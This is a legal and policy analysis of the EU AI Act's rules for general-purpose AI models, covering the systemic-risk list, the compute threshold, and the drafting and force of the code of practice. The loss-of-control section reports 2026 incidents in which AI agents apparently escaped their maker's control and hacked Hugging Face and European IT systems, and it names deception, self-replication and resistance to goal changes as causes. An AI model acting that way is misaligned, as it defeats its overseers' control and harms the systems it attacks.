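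Legislators have since dealt with one of the disputed harms themselves. The third draft of the code made it optional for companies to consider sexual images made without consent, and the final code left the matter to each company's analysis. In 2026 Parliament and the Council banned AI systems that generate such images, subject to the limits described earlier. The ban applies to systems and does not change the definition of systemic risk, but it shows that legislators can still decide such a question themselves if they consider it important enough.

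### Did the drafters interpret the law or make a political choice?

The drafters have a good textual argument. "Specific to" must exclude something, and a risk that any ten-year-old hiring program also poses is a natural candidate. *Recital 111* supports them by describing systemic risks as ones that "result from particularly high capabilities". There is also a practical argument. Whether a model treats people unfairly depends heavily on where it is used, and a developer can't test it in every hiring office or bank. The Act has separate rules for AI in those places. On this view, the experts did what the legislators had asked by identifying the dangers that grow with capability.

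But according to recital 110, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its impact, which is judged partly by its number of users. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's account, R1 took too little computation to cross the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it because so many people use it. If a model can come under the systemic-risk duties because it is popular, it would be odd for those duties to ignore every risk that comes from its popularity.

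The separate rules for AI systems also leave gaps. The rules for hiring and credit don't apply until December 2027. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, don't necessarily count as high-risk systems. They also find that the Act doesn't adequately address the fairness of agents' decisions.

The drafting history is the best evidence that the definition in Article 3(65) didn't determine the list. The definition was the same in January 2025, when discrimination was a compulsory item on the list, as in March, when it was optional. The drafters could fairly answer that they wrote the early versions in a hurry and warned that nothing in them was final, but the same experts still reached two different answers from the same definition. Manipulation stayed on the list throughout, although weaker models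 can also write propaganda and the damage depends partly on who uses them and where.

Carey offers another explanation, that a process relying on developers' expertise will favour risks engineers can quantify. That doesn't fit this case very well, because researchers have measured bias in language models for years, whereas in early 2025 nobody had a good way to quantify loss of control.

The narrow reading is reasonable, and a court might well accept it, but the definition would also have allowed a list that included discrimination. Expert knowledge couldn't settle which list to adopt. The drafters had to make a value judgment about whether a small chance of mass death matters more than a near certainty that many people will be treated unfairly, and plenty of people would make the same choice they did.

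It may not have been an unlawful one, however. Two facts weaken the negotiators' appeal to the sea-patrol judgment. The code is voluntary, and the legislators themselves chose to have the risks identified in it. The negotiators' memory of what they meant is useful evidence, but Parliament and the Council voted on the text, which contains the words "specific to".

### Loss of control

The same drafting process turned a passing phrase in recital 110, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", into a major obligation. The legislators meant that a model might pursue something its makers didn't want. The recital lists this as one example among many, without defining it or requiring anyone to act on it.

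The first draft of the code listed loss of control and automated AI research as separate risks. The second draft merged them as "loss of human oversight" and described powerful autonomous AI that people can't oversee or control and that may therefore threaten public safety. The final code covers risks from people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes such as deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals.

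A company that signs must now write scenarios in which control over its model fails. It must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests to find unexpected behaviour, and then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It must also set capability levels, including at least one the model hasn't reached, and report the results to the AI Office. How much risk the company may accept is decided separately.

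Hugging Face (2025), in *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft*, objected to the draft's main list of risks as a whole, which included loss of control. It wanted companies to focus on "more immediate concerns" instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead. The drafters' answer is in the code's preamble, where signatories recognise the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of complete scientific data is no reason to ignore a serious danger. This principle is a value judgment that makes sense if you think missing a real catastrophe is much worse than spending money on an imaginary one.

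In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their maker's control and hacked Hugging Face. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays Virkkunen's warning that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to happen again. Uuk also summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several AI policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers write that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about what happened.

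These events greatly weaken any objection that loss of control was too speculative to list. Article 3(65) covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, and some of the effects have now occurred. The drafters had little evidence when they listed this risk, but their decision proved right. It is less clear that the incidents have had a "significant impact on the Union market", and one of the Commission's questions is where the EU was affected. The code's testing duties were about a year old by then and didn't prevent the attacks.

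The incidents have no bearing on whether discrimination should have stayed on the list beside loss of control. The list could have included both, as the first two drafts did. Whether a risk is listed matters when something goes wrong. After the Hugging Face hack, no signatory could argue that loss of control was outside its duties. But if it came out that a popular model had been marking down job applicants with foreign names, its provider could reply that it had considered discrimination and concluded that this wasn't a systemic risk. The Commission would then have to argue about the words "specific to" before it could ask what the company had done for the applicants.

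## The compute threshold and how it can be changed

The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies only to some general-purpose models. Article 51 of the Act determines which ones, in practice mainly through a training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission may change this threshold.

### How a model comes under the duties

A general-purpose model has systemic-risk status if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 requires these to be evaluated using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks (standard tests that developers use to compare models). The legislators did not specify which tests to use or what score counts as high impact. The Commission can specify both by delegated act, but had not done so when it issued its *Guidelines on the scope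 of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret these articles.

For now, the law relies mainly on a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Under recital 111, the total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the computation used to make synthetic training data.

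A major practical advantage of compute is that a company knows it in advance. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but the developer has to reserve the chips months ahead. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. The Commission therefore expects companies to estimate the total before the main training run begins and to report it to two significant figures.

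The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities, taking seven criteria into account. Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins with the model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), its training data, its training compute and the kinds of input and output it handles. The remaining three, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, are the model's performance on benchmarks and other evaluations, its reach in the EU market and its number of registered end-users.

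Only the criterion on reach includes a number. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The criteria have no set weights, so two officials could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to designate a model. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, advises that a model's autonomy or its use of tools "can be decisive" when the model runs AI agents.

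AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* allows a provider above the threshold to argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission's guidelines make this difficult. The provider has to supply the evidence, its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the duties apply while the Commission considers those arguments. Good safeguards don't help, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

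The best remaining argument for an exemption is that the model isn't one of the most advanced. The Commission doesn't regard "most advanced" as a fixed level, so a model that led the field in 2023 might well qualify for an exemption in 2026. But a provider whose model the Commission designated under Annex XIII must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and then needs reasons that have arisen since the decision.

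Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published a list or announced that it has designated any model, so outsiders have to infer which models the law covers from estimates of training compute.

### Where 10^25 came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Marcelin notes in a timeline of the Act that Parliament and the Council added one. Parliament's position of June 2023 would have put duties on every "foundation model", the usual name at the time. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The December deal was a compromise that put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most capable, so the negotiators needed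 a way to identify the most capable models.

In October 2023, before the EU adopted its compute threshold, President Biden signed an executive order, since revoked, that made American developers report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. Recital 111 justifies using compute, which it calls "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", but doesn't explain the choice of 10^25.

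The legislators most likely chose 10^25 operations because it covered the best models of the day and very few others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how developers train their models, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4 and Google used 5.0 × 10^25 to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was announced in the same week as the deal. The legislators did not expect the number to last, and in the recital they called it an "initial threshold" that "should be adjusted over time".

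### Working out a model's compute

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Two models with the same training data can then fall on opposite sides of the line:

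- 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25
- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

The larger model's training compute is 3.6 times the threshold, and the smaller model's is 63% of it. The smaller model would also exceed the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

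For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek says its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them at a time, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Counting all the parameters would give nearly 6 × 10^25. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and in DeepSeek's own tests R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which Epoch believes is above the threshold.

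Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it is becoming less reliable. Models such as o1 get part of their ability from the computation they use while answering a question, which Article 51 does not count. Epoch thinks some smaller models of this type, including OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, are probably below the 10^25 threshold, although o4-mini is far better at mathematics than GPT-4, which is above it.

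### Who would drop out at 10^26

Epoch's list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, contains 33 models at or above 10^25. It also includes 22 that are probably below that level, though Epoch can't rule them out. Epoch has numerical estimates for 25 of the 33, and only two of those estimates exceed 10^26.

| Model | Developer | Epoch AI's estimate | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
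| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably not |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Metabrain | Aramco | 1.1 × 10^25 | Probably | No |

Some of these estimates are shaky. When a company keeps its figures secret, Epoch often infers the compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known totals, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 and has no figure for o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

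Still, if the threshold rose tenfold, Grok-3 would be the only model in the table certain to keep its presumption. Both models from Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known developer, would lose theirs. So would Metabrain, which was built by the Saudi oil company Aramco and is not now among the world's most advanced models. The higher threshold would exclude more models that don't need the presumption, along with more that do.

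Suppose developers release a hundred models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations, and one of them could give real help to someone making a pathogen. If the threshold is 10^25, 99 providers pay for assessments that find nothing, and one assessment may find the danger. If it is 10^26, all hundred providers save that money, but nobody has a duty to look for the danger unless the Commission designates the dangerous model first. Better research could show whether one or five of the models are dangerous, but it couldn't settle the value judgment of how many needless assessments one discovery is worth.

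The burden at least falls on companies with some money. Epoch relies on comments from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and estimates that training used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At those prices, a run that just crossed the threshold would have cost roughly ten million dollars in early 2025. But the price keeps falling, so the threshold covers smaller companies each year.

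Wrongly applying the duties to a company is easier to correct than missing a dangerous model. The company has a strong incentive to tell the Commission and ask for an exemption, whereas the Commission or the scientific panel has to discover for itself that a model below the threshold is dangerous, because its developer has no such incentive to report it. This is a good argument for setting the threshold too low rather than too high, as long as the AI Office has enough staff to deal with every company above it.

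### How the Commission can change the number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold and to add benchmarks "when necessary" for them "to reflect the state of the art". The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of what might make a change necessary, but it does not mention reducing companies' costs. If the Commission gave that as its only reason for raising the threshold, a court might find that it had exceeded its power.

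The two examples, better hardware and better algorithms, can call for opposite changes to the threshold. Better hardware makes compute cheaper, so the leading developers use more of it, and the threshold has to rise to cover only their models. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so the threshold has to fall to keep covering models with that ability. The legal definition supports raising the threshold, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. But a model that could help someone attack a power grid is still dangerous after a rival releases a better one. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to weigh how advanced a model is relative to others against how much harm it could do.

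The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI* reproduces the amending procedure in Article 97. For the threshold it would work like this:

1. The Commission drafts the delegated act and consults experts whom the member states have chosen. They advise but do not vote. Recital 111 adds that the AI Office should also talk to scientists, industry and civil society.
2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
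3. The usual three months for objections begin, and either institution can double them. If both say early on that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner.
4. To block it, Parliament needs 361 of its 720 members, or the Council needs 20 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. The usual 15 governments are not enough, because the treaty sets a higher bar when the Council is not voting on a Commission proposal. Anyone who abstains or stays away helps the Commission.

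Neither Parliament nor the Council can amend the delegated act. If the Commission proposed 10^26 and a majority in Parliament preferred 3 × 10^25, Parliament could only accept the Commission's figure or keep the old one. An act that the Commission adopted on 1 February 2027 would take effect at the start of May, or at the start of August if either institution asked for more time.

By the autumn of 2028, nine months before the first five-year term ends, the Commission must report on how it has used its delegated powers. The term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects by about the start of May 2029.

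All these controls apply to a decision to change the threshold. Parliament and the Council can reject a new threshold or revoke the Commission's power to set one, which would leave 10^25 in place. They can't make the Commission propose a different figure. They could write one into the Act themselves, but they would normally need a Commission proposal to do so.

They could also go to court. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled, in a case brought by Sweden, that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt a delegated act on chemicals that disrupt hormones. But in that case the legislators had set a deadline, and the Commission had missed it. They set no deadline in Article 51(3), only the words "when necessary", so the Commission's lawyers would have plenty of room to argue that it had not broken the law.

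### The dispute of 2026

According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi 2026), an April 2026 article from the news service MLex, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to use its power to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months. The critics presumably wanted a higher threshold, since they complained that the current one reflected the technology of 2023.

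The European Commission's official text of Article 51, which incorporates the amendments of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25. Parliament and the Council could have changed the number when they amended the Act in the first half of the year, but did not. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. Mätzler (2026) reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not moved to change the threshold since.

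The critics are right that the most advanced models are now trained with far more compute than the threshold. Epoch AI calculates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the threshold. Companies have probably carried out larger runs without publishing the figures. The law presumes that a model at 10^25 matches "the most advanced models", which is hard to believe, though such a model may still be useful and even dangerous.

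The number of models is also growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the number above 10^25 at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The AI Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). With the same staff, that would be roughly three to eight models per person. An official who has to read eight sets of risk assessments will read each less carefully, so a low threshold could weaken supervision of the models that matter most.

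Raising the threshold to 10^26 would not solve this for long. At fivefold growth a year, leading developers increase their compute tenfold in about 17 months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 projection is close to the number of models Epoch had found above 10^25 in mid-2025. Epoch concluded that regulators who use compute thresholds must either handle many models or keep raising them.

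The threshold could also move automatically, for example by being set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Epoch's median projection is that about 11 notable models a year would be above that level by 2030, which a small office could manage. Such a rule would fit the legal definition better than any fixed number. However, it would depend on figures that companies often keep secret, and the presumption would stop applying to older models merely because newer ones had used much more compute.

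There are also reasons to leave the threshold alone. Bertuzzi described the issue as a test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability, and predictability matters to companies that plan training runs months ahead. Providers can challenge the presumption, so the Commission can exempt outdated models from it case by case. Better benchmarks might eventually identify models with systemic risk more accurately than any compute figure, and the Commission may be waiting for them. But Article 51(3) already lets it add benchmarks and raise the threshold in the same delegated act, which seems better than waiting.

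### Thresholds that nobody can veto

The Commission has set other compute thresholds without following any of this procedure. In its July 2025 guidelines, it had to explain which models count as general-purpose. The legislators had defined them as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but had set no compute threshold. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

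The Commission derived the figure from another of the Act's recitals, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters. It estimated that developers use roughly 10^23 operations to train a model of that size on a large amount of data. By the formula above, this would mean about 17 trillion tokens. The criterion is only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech stays outside the rules however much compute its training took, and an unusually versatile model can come under them even if its training took less than 10^23 operations.

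The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission first proposed a number of 10^22 in its draft, then raised it tenfold so that fewer models would qualify. The Commission explained in a footnote that universities and non-profit groups had trained the smaller models among its examples only for research, and that it considered these models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

That view is reasonable, but adopting it also means deciding who deserves protection from what. A provider whose model falls below the threshold will normally have no duty under the Act to adopt a copyright policy or publish a summary of its training content. A novelist who suspects that a company used her books to train a model of 5 × 10^22 operations could probably have consulted such a summary under the draft, but probably can't under the final text.

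The Commission opened a public consultation on the guidelines on 22 April 2025, closed it a month later, presented a version to the AI Board on 30 June and published the guidelines on 18 July. This took less time than Parliament and the Council would have had to object to a delegated act, and neither had a vote on the guidelines. The Commission could therefore change the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model tenfold by writing a new draft, whereas it can make a change of that size to the Article 51 threshold only if Parliament and the Council do not object.

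The guidelines also deal with companies that modify someone else's model, for instance by training it further on legal or medical texts. The legislators had not specified when such a company becomes a provider with its own duties. The Commission says it generally does if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or about 5 trillion additional tokens. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

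The Commission acknowledges that few companies modify models on that scale and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". It reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, so the modifier should take over the duty to assess it. The presumption of high-impact capabilities also carries over to the new version.

The weakness of the one-third rule is that a modification's danger doesn't depend much on its size. Researchers have removed the safety training from openly available models with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Under the rule, somebody who did this and released the result would normally not become its provider, and the original developer would have to have anticipated the change. That may be the right way to divide responsibility, since the original developer knows the model best and chose to release it openly.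 But when the Commission picked the fraction, it was also deciding who should answer for a harm.

Like the Commission's other guidelines, these do not bind providers, but the Commission wrote that it will base its enforcement on them. A company that disagrees with the one-third rule therefore has to be willing to fight a case over it, and most will apply the rule instead.

### Leaving the number alone

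The legislators expected the Commission to adjust the threshold, so leaving it unchanged is also a decision about the companies and people it affects now. In December 2023, a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations covered a handful of models. It now covers dozens, and companies well behind the frontier must meet requirements that the legislators had in mind for those at the front.

So leaving the number unchanged has steadily widened the law's reach. People who accept all of Epoch's estimates could still disagree about the threshold, because some may welcome the wider reach out of fear that a mid-sized model will help somebody do serious harm, while others may worry more about the cost to European developers or about overloading the AI Office.

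The Commission may have kept the threshold at 10^25 because it doesn't yet know how well other measures predict capability, in which case it is waiting for facts rather than making a value judgment. But it doesn't have to explain why it has left the threshold unchanged. When it adopts a delegated act, it must give reasons, which Parliament and the Council can examine before deciding whether to object. Without an act, they have no text to examine and no period in which to object.

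In the meantime, the Commission can change the threshold in practice by granting exemptions. It has said that it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold when a provider claims that the model isn't among the most advanced. If it regularly exempted models at 2 × 10^25 but not those at 2 × 10^26, the effective threshold would lie somewhere in between, although the figure in Article 51 would still be 10^25. Parliament and the Council have no part in those decisions.

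## The code of practice: who wrote it and what force it has

The Act gives providers of general-purpose models little detail on how to meet their obligations. Article 53 requires all of them to document their models and adopt a copyright policy, and Article 55 requires those with systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks. In Article 56, Parliament and the Council left most of the practical questions to codes of practice.

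Article 56 requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice, which should cover at least how providers keep their documentation up to date, how detailed their summaries of training content should be, which systemic risks exist, and how providers should manage them. The legislators wanted a code by 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August, when the duties began, the Commission could impose common rules instead. Companies had a good reason to take part, since they would have had less chance to shape the Commission's binding rules.

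### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen experts, most of them academics, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, one with assessing systemic risks, one with reducing them, and one with organising that work inside a company. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, chaired the group on reducing risks.

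Nearly a thousand companies, researchers, campaign groups and other participants joined the process. They attended plenary sessions and workshops and commented on the drafts. The chairs held separate workshops with model developers. After three drafts, the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, nearly ten weeks late. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter, which contains ten of the code's twelve commitments, is only for providers of systemic-risk models.

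Participants never voted on the text, so when a publisher and a model developer asked for opposite changes, the chairs had to choose. Some choices were about clear drafting, but others were value judgments, such as which harms to put on the main list of systemic risks.

### Complaints about influence

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in spring 2025 that the process favoured big technology companies, most of which are American. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* quotes their claims that these companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and "weakened the rules around advanced AI". The Commission denied that the companies had more access than others.

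The legislators planned for a difference in access. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while campaigners, academics and other companies may "support the process". A practical reason for this is that people writing rules for testing models need to know which tests developers can run, and the developers know best. But a developer also saves money if it convinces the drafters that a test is unworkable, and in a meeting reserved for developers there may be nobody to disagree.

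It is harder to show that the companies got what they wanted. The third draft made assessing discrimination optional, which fits the campaigners' account. But technology companies complained that the drafts were too restrictive, and Meta refused to sign the final version. The companies could still have weakened the text, even if they disliked the result. The drafts don't show whose comments persuaded the chairs to make their changes.

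The same two groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. The AI Office had hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to help with the drafting, and the groups objected to the two consultancies. Wavestone had announced in 2023 that it would work with Microsoft to introduce the Copilot assistant in French companies, and in 2024 it won a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award. Intellera belongs to the Accenture group, which earns substantial revenue from selling generative AI services.

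These ties do not prove that a consultant changed the code, and the chairs were responsible for the text. But this kind of influence is almost impossible to prove afterwards, which is why the EU has rules on conflicts of interest. The Commission's tender excluded bidders with conflicting interests "which may negatively affect the contract performance", so officials had to decide which commercial ties were serious enough to disqualify a bidder. A consultancy that earns money by installing Microsoft's AI products seems a poor choice to help with rules for Microsoft, at least if other qualified bidders were available. The Ombudsman had warned the Commission in 2020 about giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned.

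### Who decides that a code is good enough

An adequacy assessment is the official judgment on whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Under the original Article 56, the AI Office and the AI Board had to make this assessment. The Commission and the Board both found the code adequate on 1 August 2025, three weeks after its publication and one day before the duties took effect. Since the 2026 amendment, the Board has only advised on the assessment.

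The assessors can check whether a code mentions every duty by comparing it with the Act. They also have to decide whether the code's measures are enough to fulfil each duty, and the legislators gave them no test for that. For example, Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks, without specifying how far. A code can cover that duty with strict or loose limits, and the word "adequate" doesn't specify how loose the limits can be for the Commission to accept them.

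The Commission was also badly placed to reject the code. If it had found the code inadequate on 1 August, providers would have had new legal duties the next day and no agreed way to meet them. Commission staff would then have had to write common rules themselves. The Commission had also chosen the chairs, hired the consultants and commented on the drafts, so rejecting the code would have meant partly rejecting its own work.

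### What a signature is worth

A provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard covers the same duties. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity. The code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory can follow it fully and still, in principle, break the law.

Signing the code has considerable practical benefits. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would supervise signatories mainly by checking whether they follow the code. It must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission also promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

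A provider that doesn't sign the code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission suggests that it compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and warns that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. So a provider that rejects the code will probably still have to measure itself against what thirteen experts wrote. This is reasonable from the Commission's point of view, because it would otherwise have to learn a different compliance system for each provider.

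About two dozen companies were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The large Chinese developers weren't on it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta had announced in July that it wouldn't sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

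Kaplan had a point about the scope. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains relatively little on the malicious misuse of AI agents, whereas the code requires extensive measures against misuse and for cybersecurity. The drafters could reply that these measures only spell out the general duty to reduce systemic risks, and that signing is voluntary. The Commission weakens the second argument by also using the code as its yardstick for those who don't sign.

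The Commission also publishes commentary on the code. Its report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company answers for systemic risk. A signatory must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. It must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

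The report interprets this using the usual methods for statutes, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also applies general principles of EU law, including *effet utile*, under which lawyers prefer the interpretation that gives a rule practical effect. It then turns the results into priorities and a detailed checklist, which a compliance officer at a signatory would be unwise to ignore, even though the code is voluntary.

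### General validity, a power the Commission never used

Until July 2026, the Commission could give a code "general validity" by implementing act, but the legislators never defined the term. It could have meant only that authorities throughout the EU had to accept the code as a way of showing compliance. Under a broader reading, the code would have applied to providers that had not signed it, so Meta would have had to follow a code it had publicly rejected.

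On the ambitious reading, approval would have turned a voluntary document into something close to legislation. The Court might well have objected, because implementing acts may not supplement a law and so cannot impose duties that go beyond the Act. Even on the modest reading, approval would have added two checks. A committee of member states would have voted on the code, and the Commission would have adopted a binding act that somebody could challenge in court.

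The legislators removed the Commission's power to formally approve codes on the grounds that codes have little legal effect. This reasoning is slightly circular, because formal approval was the one step that could have given a code more legal effect. Removing the power does protect companies from having a voluntary code forced on them. But it also leaves the adequacy assessment as the Commission's only formal verdict on a code, and that assessment is very hard to challenge. The Commission issued its 2025 assessment as an opinion, and under the EU treaties the Court of Justice does not review the legality of opinions.

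### The missing energy figures

One member of the European Parliament believed that the code contradicted the Act on the electricity that AI models use. His complaint became the first real test of what happens when a voluntary code narrows a legal duty.

*AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) describes how negotiators weakened the climate provisions in Parliament's position of June 2023, particularly those on the energy AI uses when people run it. The legislators were entitled to make that value judgment. They kept a duty to record energy use for general-purpose models. Annex XI requires a provider's technical documentation to include the model's "known or estimated energy consumption".

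If a provider doesn't know its model's energy consumption, the legislators allow it to base the figure on the computational resources it used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. Providers give the documentation to the authorities on request, not to the public. According to White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, the AI Office can demand it without prior notice, but providers of models launched before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

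The code includes a form for this documentation, on which providers report the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures. If a provider cannot estimate the amount because a chip or computing supplier has not given it critical information, it only has to state what kind of information it lacks.

The exception would matter less if an estimate were impossible without the supplier's help. But a rough one takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Consider a model that took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, like the larger one in the earlier example. Suppose each chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling:

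- Chip time: (3.6 × 10^25) ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 9 × 10^10 seconds, or 25 million hours
- Energy: 25 million hours × 1.4 kilowatts = 35 million kilowatt-hours, or 35,000 megawatt-hours

That is about as much electricity as 10,000 European households use in a year. If the provider knows only that each chip performs between 3 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^14 operations a second and draws between one and two kilowatts, the estimate ranges from 20,000 to 67,000 megawatt-hours. That range is too wide for comparing two similar models, but it would still tell an official roughly how much electricity the training used.

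The exception is easiest to defend for a company that trains a model through a cloud service and never learns which chips were used. The company could still guess, but the AI Office might learn more from a statement of what is missing than from a guess that looks like a measurement. People can reasonably disagree about whether a bad number is better than none. But the drafters reopened that question after Parliament and the Council had settled it by writing "estimated" into the Annex and allowing providers to work from computation.

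A figure "may" be based on computation, and the word "may" more naturally refers to how the provider makes its estimate. A defender of the code might read it as permission not to make one, but then the duty to give a "known or estimated" figure would apply only to providers that chose to comply. The Act left the drafters much less room here than it did on systemic risks, where the words "specific to" supported more than one list.

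### The complaint and the Commission's answer

The MEP was Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who had followed the Act throughout the legislative process. *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that he wrote to Commission vice-president Virkkunen on 29 July 2025, calling the exception a last-minute loophole that defied the legal text and asking the Commission to deal with it in the adequacy assessment. Three days later the Commission found the code adequate, with the exception still in it.

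In October, Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the exception violated the binding text and made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*).

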